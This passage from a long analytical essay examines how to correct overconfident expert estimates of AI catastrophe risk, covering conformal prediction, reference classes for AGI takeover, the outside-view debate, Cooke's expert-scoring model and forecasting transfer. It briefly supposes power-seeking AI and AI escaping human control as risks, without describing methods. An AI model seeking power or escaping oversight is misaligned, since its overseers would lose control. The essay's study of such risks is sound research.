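The reply doesn't solve the reference class problem, because estimates belong to many classes too. The cyberattack panel's figure is an expert judgement, a forecast about AI, a forecast about crime and an estimate with a very wide stated range, and it isn't clear which similarity matters most. NATO officials and Canadian intelligence analysts both judged political questions, yet the officials were overconfident and the analysts too cautious, which suggests that working conditions matter more than subject. On the other hand, the superforecasters in the 2022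 tournament used similar methods for every question, yet expected too little progress in AI and too much in green hydrogen, so subject may matter as well.

### What exchangeability requires

The answer depends on exchangeability, the assumption that past errors and the new one could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. If it holds, an analyst doesn't need to assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Suppose the analyst has 19 past normalised errors, ignoring their signs. The new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. A range that extends as far as the largest past error will therefore contain the truth at least 95% of the time.

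Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. A 99% range needs at least 99 past errors, and the superforecasters' four errors on AI can support at most an 80% range.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much protection remains when the assumption fails. If a range is meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the real probability is at least

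1 − α − Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on past error *i*, and *d*ᵢ is how far the joint distribution of all the errors changes when that error swaps places with the new one. The measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With 99 equally weighted past errors, each weight is 1/100. If every *d*ᵢ is 0.1, a 95% range still contains the truth at least 85% of the time.

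Two of the records can show how much a bad match would reduce coverage. Suppose an analyst sets the panel's 95% range from physical measurements, so that it extends 3.8 standard errors each way, but the panel's errors follow the curve that Shlyakhter fitted to population projections. The truth will then fall outside the range 24% of the time instead of 5%. The two records' curves differ by 23 percentage points in the chance of an error larger than three standard errors, so the distance between them is at least 0.23. For independent errors, *d*ᵢ can be almost twice this distance, and the formula's lower bound on coverage is then no more than about 54%, compared with actual coverage of 76%.

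An analyst can reduce the loss by giving more weight to the past errors that seem most relevant, provided the weights are fixed beforehand. But lower weights leave less data and usually widen the range. If every weight is zero, the range includes every possible value, so the guarantee holds perfectly but the range is useless to a regulator.

The loss also matters more for small probabilities. Adding two percentage points raises a 5% chance of a miss to 7%, but raises a 1 in 10,000 chance to about 1 in 50.

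None of this can be calculated for an AI catastrophe, because the panel has no errors about catastrophic damage yet, so nobody can measure their distance from the borrowed ones. By contrast, when Barber and colleagues tested their method on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states, they had the true value for every reading and could check how often the predicted ranges contained it. Ordinary 90% ranges did so only 85% of the time, partly because the transfers became harder to predict in the middle of the period. Giving recent errors more weight raised this to 89%.

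If the panel's errors are more spread out than the borrowed ones, its corrected range will be too narrow, and if they are less spread out, it will be too wide. Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell which to expect without further assumptions, and that no method can guarantee coverage for a case that "bears no resemblance" to the past data. The mathematics therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that *u* = 1 is a minimum for an AI panel. That claim depends on the argument that the panel's task is harder than a physicist's.

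### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to find reference classes for the event itself. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, and the table gives its figures for the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
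| Species that die out when a more capable one arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Incidents involving current AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
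| Weighted average of the classes | | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the same extinctions give three different figures, depending on which animals count as comparable to superhuman AI. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, which gives 50% for humans alone. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 primate species, and the average for a primate species is 0.11%.

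The row for inventions has a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on what Freitas-Groff assumed before counting any inventions. Under that assumption, the estimate after *n* threatening inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). The estimate therefore also depends on how many past inventions someone considers threatening. Seven give about 6%, and 80 give 0.6%.

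The last row changes by a factor of more than 100 depending on the type of average. If one class gives a 10% risk and another gives 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, nearly all of it from the larger figure, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the classes is right and nobody knows which, but the geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a rough measurement of the same risk, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Nothing in the data shows which is true. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next smallest figure, which makes the result depend partly on figures such as 1 in 5 billion.

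Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one figure must be wrong, because the geometric mean for current AI systems is higher than the highest estimate that went into it. The report is still useful for showing which comparisons lead to which conclusions. People who think the risk is several percent are probably relying on what humans did to other animals or on the limited evidence from past inventions, while those who think it is tiny are probably comparing AI with asteroids.

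All these figures are base rates, so they can give a panel a starting point but can't correct its stated range.

### The dispute over the outside view

People who favour reference classes often call their approach the outside view. The term comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore statistics about similar ones. Taking the outside view means ignoring a project's plan, which is the basis of the inside view, and predicting its future from how similar projects turned out.

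Kahneman's best-known example is a team he led to write a school textbook, which its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. In a McKinsey Quarterly account, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke. He claims only that the outside view gives a rough idea of the right answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

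Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents to the 59 rated 7 or above. For every one of the 59, the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager had given a project a 10 because it was the first installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic, although the company had installed the program in nearly 1,000 other places.

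This is a good reason to be suspicious when AI researchers say that their subject is unprecedented. But it can't show that they are wrong, because the study found precedents for IT projects by looking them up, and nobody can look up an earlier superintelligent AI. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' more useful advice here is to divide a project without a precedent into parts that have one. The cyberattack model already divides an attack into steps, and some of them, such as gaining administrator rights, happen often enough for someone to keep a record of errors in estimating them.

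Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepts the evidence from studies of planning but denies that it extends to AI. In one experiment, students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was when they usually finished. Predicting when they will finish their next essay is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn from it, which is close to assuming exchangeability. Yudkowsky objects that self-improving AI doesn't come from any barrel people have already sampled.

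When a new risk doesn't clearly belong with any set of past cases, each side in an argument can pick the reference class that suits it, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One critic put predictions of superintelligence in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry, each of which began a period of much faster growth than the one before, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would compare AI with the origin of life, but he prefers to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

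Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one comparison. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum and thought people should ask how well each abstraction had worked before. That test is sensible, but Yudkowsky's preferred abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving", have little record of successful prediction, and Hanson's growth modes provide only four cases.

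In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that the term "outside view" now covers too many methods. Kokotajlo had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, trusting a survey, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from planning supports using reference classes, but the other methods get credit for it too. Some readers still wanted to keep the distinction between outside and inside views, because outside-view methods rely on finding patterns and inside-view methods on finding mechanisms.

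The complaint applies to corrections for overconfidence too. Doubling a panel's range because "experts are overconfident" is intuition, even if it sounds like the outside view, unless the factor comes from a record that others can examine and reject, such as Shlyakhter's physics data. Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the Space Shuttle is only an analogy for AI.

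### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, but this record can't show how likely AI extinction is, even though it concerns the same outcome, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each face three predicted dooms. If each doom has a 10% chance of being real, about 729 planets survive. If each has a 0.1% chance, about 997 do. In both cases, the survivors on every planet remember three false alarms out of three, so they can't use that record to work out which chance they faced.

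Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk. Even if it is, the evidence is weak, because survival was only about 1.4 times as likely on the safer planets.

The list of failed predictions is also hard to compile fairly. A contributor to *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 discussion on a futurist mailing list, objected to using predictions of unprecedented events as a class because there is no ready-made list of them, so people will tend to remember successes or failures depending on what they want to prove. Many people who gave warnings also never said that disaster was certain. The specialists who gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years weren't wrong when it didn't happen.

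Smaller catastrophes do leave a record, because people survive to compare them with the forecasts. Even $500 billion in damage would leave plenty of people to check the cyberattack panel's estimate. Small events can also help with estimates of larger ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture.

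The same calculation for AI would require an estimate of how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI-enabled attacks that cost at least $1 billion happen ten times a decade. If losses follow the power law that Sornette and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, with an exponent of 0.7, attacks that cost at least $100 billion will happen about 0.4 times a decade. If the exponent is 1.4, they will happen about 0.016 times a decade, 25 times less often. Telling these exponents apart would require data on many attacks, and a few very large attacks might not follow the power law.

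A record of small disasters is most useful for estimating the risk of larger disasters with the same cause. Asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, but an AI system that escapes human control differs from a ransomware attack in more than scale. Freitas-Groff extrapolated from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people, but described the result as tenuous and a poor fit.

### Refusing, choosing or combining

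Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to put a number on extinction risk. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader objected that the risk could also be high, so policies should make sense in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI developers should have to prove their models safe could accept all the statistical arguments and still support the opposite policy.

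Refusing to borrow any record is harder for a regulator who has already set a numerical limit. If the regulator keeps the panel's estimate of a 1.8% chance of exceeding $100 billion without correcting it, the regulator is assuming that the panel judged its own uncertainty perfectly. No record supports that assumption for a panel of this kind. To refuse consistently, the regulator would also have to discard the panel's estimate and regulate by other means, such as fixed safety requirements.

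Choosing one record lets everyone see what the correction assumes. The Swedish official's approach shows how to use a record that isn't very similar to the problem. If the regulator treats the physics correction as a minimum, the panel's estimate fails under a $100 billion limit, and the regulator doesn't need to decide whether a larger correction would be better. Under a $500 billion limit, the estimate passes with the minimum correction but could still fail, because the right correction may be larger.

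Other analysts combine several sources. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model that starts from six probabilities, including the chance that companies build power-seeking AI and the chance that people fail to stop it. Reviewers' estimates give a median risk of existential catastrophe of about 9%. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers to show how much they disagree. In that distribution, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17%. Users can then add outside-view arguments, such as the comparison with a more capable species, and decide how much weight to give each.

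The cyberattack panel could combine error records in the same way, as long as the records correct the same fault. The chance of exceeding $500 billion is 3% with the physics correction and 13% with the energy correction, so giving them equal weight makes it about 8%. The estimate fails the 5% test once the energy record gets more than about a fifth of the weight. Reasonable people could easily choose weights on either side of that, and there are no past data to show who would be right.

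## How can a record be tested before anyone relies on it?

Without past data to decide between the records, an analyst can test the cyberattack panel itself. The analyst can ask its members questions about their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn, though nobody can test them on catastrophes. The mathematician Roger Cooke built a method called the classical model around such questions, and analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

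### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The analyst first writes the test questions, usually about ten. For the cyberattack panel, one question might be how many victims ransomware gangs will name on their websites next month. Each expert answers with three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low figure and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above the high figure.

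The calibration score measures how far the results depart from those shares. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula as

T = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have. T is zero for a perfect match. The score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst looks up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

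Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, one falls above it and four fall in each middle interval, so T is 0.9 and the score is 0.83. For the second, three fall below, three fall above and two fall in each middle interval, so T is 15 and the score is 0.002.

Experts could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for experts who concentrate their probability on a narrower range of values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the pooled answer the best score on the test questions. Calibration usually determines which experts get the most weight. The first expert's calibration score is more than 400 times the second's, whereas even a twofold difference in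 informativeness is large.

The classical model determines whose answers count but doesn't widen any expert's range, so it can't help much if the whole panel is overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoid the word "calibration" because engineers tend to think the method adjusts experts' answers, as they would adjust an instrument.

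The test answers do form an error record, though, from experts who worked much as an AI-risk panel does. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Yet the equal-weight average of each panel's distributions passed the usual 5% test in 32 of the 33 studies. Murray and colleagues' simulation picks an expert at random for each run, which is close to an equal-weight average, so the panel's pooled range may need less correction than its members' own ranges.

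However, passing is weak evidence of good calibration. With ten questions, 90% ranges can miss the true answer four times, twice on each side, and still pass. The result also depends on averaging the experts' distributions rather than the ends of their ranges. If one expert expects damage of $1 billion to $3 billion and another expects $20 billion to $60 billion, averaging the ends gives $10.5 billion to $31.5 billion, which excludes everything the first expert thought likely. Averaging the ends failed the test in 18 of the 33 studies.

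### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but only on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies, and adds that the comparison measured success with the same score used to set the weights.

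A proper test would compare the experts' pooled answers with the true values of the quantities they were hired to estimate, but those values rarely become known. Researchers instead use some of the test questions to set each expert's weight, then check how well the weighted panel does on the rest.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested how the model performs on new questions by holding back one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them, which would happen by luck about a fifth of the time. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) applied the same technique to 40 studies and found no significant advantage over equal weights. They doubted that test questions were worth writing.

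Cooke responds that holding back one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the average chance of tails drops to 32%, just when the analyst uses it to predict the missing tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the average chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, this makes the panel look about 100 times worse than it is. Small sets of questions also give unstable results. Cooke (2008) reports that removing one of ten questions can easily change the pooled calibration score by a factor of two or three.

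Colson and Cooke therefore held back a fifth of the questions in each study and averaged the results over every way of choosing that fifth. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. Their typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on the held-back ones, and in the worst study they scored less than half as well as equal weights. Cooke was evaluating his own method, but the analysis is more thorough than the critics' and avoids the bias in theirs.

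The kind of improvement that weighting brings matters more here than how often it outperforms equal weighting. On new questions, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Weighting therefore suits someone who wants a sharper estimate, but equal weights look safer for a regulator who needs a limit on damage and worries mainly that the panel's range is too narrow.

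Test questions can also mislead if their answers share a cause. Suppose a panel answers questions about ransom payments, phishing and stolen passwords over the same three months, and then a company releases an AI model that makes all of these crimes easier. A well-calibrated expert's estimates would be too low on every question because of one surprise. Calleo found that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because if the errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

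Analysts have begun to use the same weights for panels of language models, such as Murray and colleagues' simulated experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that the weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

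### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

All of these studies test experts on questions similar to those used to set their weights. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a harder test, because the same people predicted both events that have since happened and the risk of catastrophes by 2100. If the accurate forecasters had mostly given low risks, or mostly high ones, that would have been some reason to believe them.

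The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Nobody can therefore use this record to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI and the experts' 3%. If the people who did best on short-run questions were given more weight, any change in the estimate would be due to chance. This is a serious problem for any plan to apply Cooke's weights to estimates of extinction, because the weights assume that performance on the test questions helps predict performance on the real one.

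The result doesn't show whether the risk estimates are accurate. If every forecaster's estimate were ten times too low, whether or not they were accurate on other questions, the correlation would still be zero. The result also doesn't show whether people's ranges were too narrow. A correction for that would apply to everyone's estimate, so we could make it without knowing whom to believe.

The test could also have missed a weak link, because thirty-eight questions give only a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to check whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks.

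### Does forecasting skill carry over?

The tournament result is part of a wider dispute about transfer, or whether calibration on one kind of question carries over to another. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on a precise question about next year's test scores but badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. They also see no evidence on how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to forecasting skill.

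AI forecasters have made the question more pressing. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers don't know how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

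This matters for the cyberattack panel because its main questions are conditional on what the attackers' AI can do. A simulated or human expert with an excellent record on elections might still answer such questions poorly.

Alexander describes how researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to measure the decline. They reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to see what the change caused, then compare the result with an AI's forecast. Real politics is harder to predict than a game, but the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts might be similar in both. Relying on this is another assumption about transfer, though a more modest one.

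Alexander's other example is AI itself. Last summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but it fits a pattern that Todd also found, in which good geopolitical forecasters underestimate AI.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities have much worse records on politics and culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and roughly how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. It also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, but neither happened. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, predicted that China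 would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Nardo thinks that the capability forecasts succeeded because their authors extended steady trends that other people found too strange to believe, and that politics has few such trends. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two scenarios, which share an author. The AI Digest survey offers some support, since its forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue or public concern.

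Predicting test scores well shows skill at only part of the panel's task. Colson and Cooke's results suggest that skill carries over between similar questions in the same field, so a record should count more the closer it is to the panel's task.

### What makes a record suitable?

How closely a record matches the AI risk estimates depends on who made its estimates, what method they used, how far ahead they looked, and whether the compilers kept the largest errors. The table compares the five records and Cooke's test questions on these points.

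| Record | Who estimated, and how | How far ahead | Are the worst misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Physicists, from experiments | Fixed quantities | In Bailey's data but not Shlyakhter's |
| Population and energy | Agencies, from models | About 3 to 12 years | Not in Shlyakhter's data |
| AI predictions | AI experts and forecasters, by judgement | Mostly under 3 years | Partly, since many questions are unresolved |
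| Geopolitical forecasts | Volunteers, officials and analysts, by judgement | Mostly months | Mostly |
| Rare disasters | Engineers, by combining smaller failures | Decades | Yes, but successes are missing |
| Cooke's test questions | Experts in many fields, by stating ranges | Already known or soon known | Mostly |

No record does well on every point, so an analyst has to decide which matters most. Method is probably a better guide than subject, since the NATO officials and the Canadian analysts erred in opposite directions. Cooke's record has the closest method, but it contains no catastrophes and few long-range forecasts. Matching the forecast horizon may matter less than it seems, since Shlyakhter's energy projections were no better calibrated at shorter horizons.

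Including every miss is hard because some huge errors are only typing mistakes or confused units. An analyst can at least show how much the correction depends on the extreme cases by calculating it with and without them. The version that includes them is usually the relevant one for a regulator concerned with catastrophes.

The record should also show the same kind of error as the new estimate. Nobody knows in advance what kind that will be, but test questions with known answers can help identify it. On 20 such questions, a well-calibrated panel's 90% ranges should miss about two true values. A panel as overconfident as Shlyakhter's physicists (*u* = 1) would miss about seven, and one as overconfident as his population forecasters (*u* = 3) would miss about 11. If nearly all the misses were on the high side, the panel's ranges would need shifting rather than widening.

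Twenty independent questions would usually be enough to distinguish a well-calibrated panel from one as overconfident as the physicists or the forecasters, but would sometimes be too few to tell those two levels of overconfidence apart. The test would be less reliable if the answers shared a common cause. A panel that is well calibrated on monthly ransom payments may also still be overconfident about a disaster.

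Publishing the reasons for choosing a record before calculating the corrected estimate helps only partly. Anyone who knows the field already knows that the energy record implies a much larger correction than the physics record, so they could still choose a record for the result it gives. A regulator could reduce this problem by having one group choose the record based on a description of how it was compiled, and another group apply it.

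### Holding back a field

An analyst can also test a correction on a field where people know the answers. The next table shows how often 95% ranges from other records miss the true value before and after the physics correction. The first two rows use the curves Shlyakhter fitted to the projections, and the others use the rough normalised errors for the 2022 AI forecasts, the 1975 reactor study and the 1982 Shuttle estimate by Wiggins.

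| Field held back | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Population projections | 48% | 24% |
| Energy projections | 52% | 28% |
| Superforecasters on AI | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Experts on AI | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Reactor core melts | 0 or 1 of 1, depending on which accidents count | 0 of 1 |
| Shuttle losses | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The physics correction halves the misses in population and energy projections, but still leaves more than the 5% expected of a good 95% range. It would have been enough for the reactor study and the Shuttle estimate. That is mildly encouraging, but two cases are too few to show that it would usually be enough. It does little for the AI forecasts, which needed to be shifted.

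In the reverse test, ranges corrected with the population record would contain nearly all the physical measurements but would be about twice as wide as necessary.

A correction could pass this test in every field where the answers are known and still fail for AI, because those are the fields where ordinary events reveal the answers. A failure is more informative than a pass. For example, the physics correction fails on the two records that depend most on human behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that it's large enough for cybercrime.

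### Pooling records

Since no single record fits, an analyst may prefer to combine several. Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for risk models, citing weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. The resulting forecasts are well calibrated and precise.

Weather forecasters can set those weights because they see the weather every day. For catastrophic AI damage, the weights have to come from judgement, and the result depends on them more as the limit rises. At $10 trillion, or 1,000 times the panel's median, the physics correction gives a 0.4% chance of exceeding the limit and the energy correction gives 4.9%. Equal weights give 2.6%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the energy record. Far from the median, an average of this kind is mostly the most pessimistic record's probability multiplied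 by its weight. Publishing the result for several sets of weights would let readers see this.

### Checking single steps against experiments

Experiments can test some steps in the cyberattack model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with randomised trials of how much AI helps novice hackers, before feeding the trial results into the model. If the panel expected AI to double the success rate at one step and a trial found that AI raised it by a tenth, the panel could learn from that error.

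Such trials can show that confident impressions are wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without AI, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Experts who rely on their own experience of AI could therefore get even the direction of its effect wrong.

Trial results go out of date quickly, though, because a better model may appear before the researchers publish. The participants are volunteers rather than criminals with money at stake. A trial also needs a group working without AI, while records of real attacks without AI will become harder to find as more criminals use it.

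Accurate estimates for each step can still produce the wrong total, because most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out each of three steps. If those chances are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of being able to carry out all three. But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and if the three abilities always occur together, the chance is 50%. Separate trials of each step would give the same results in both cases. A trial in which people attempt a whole attack on a practice network could distinguish the two cases, but it would not show how many gangs would try the attack or what their victims would lose.
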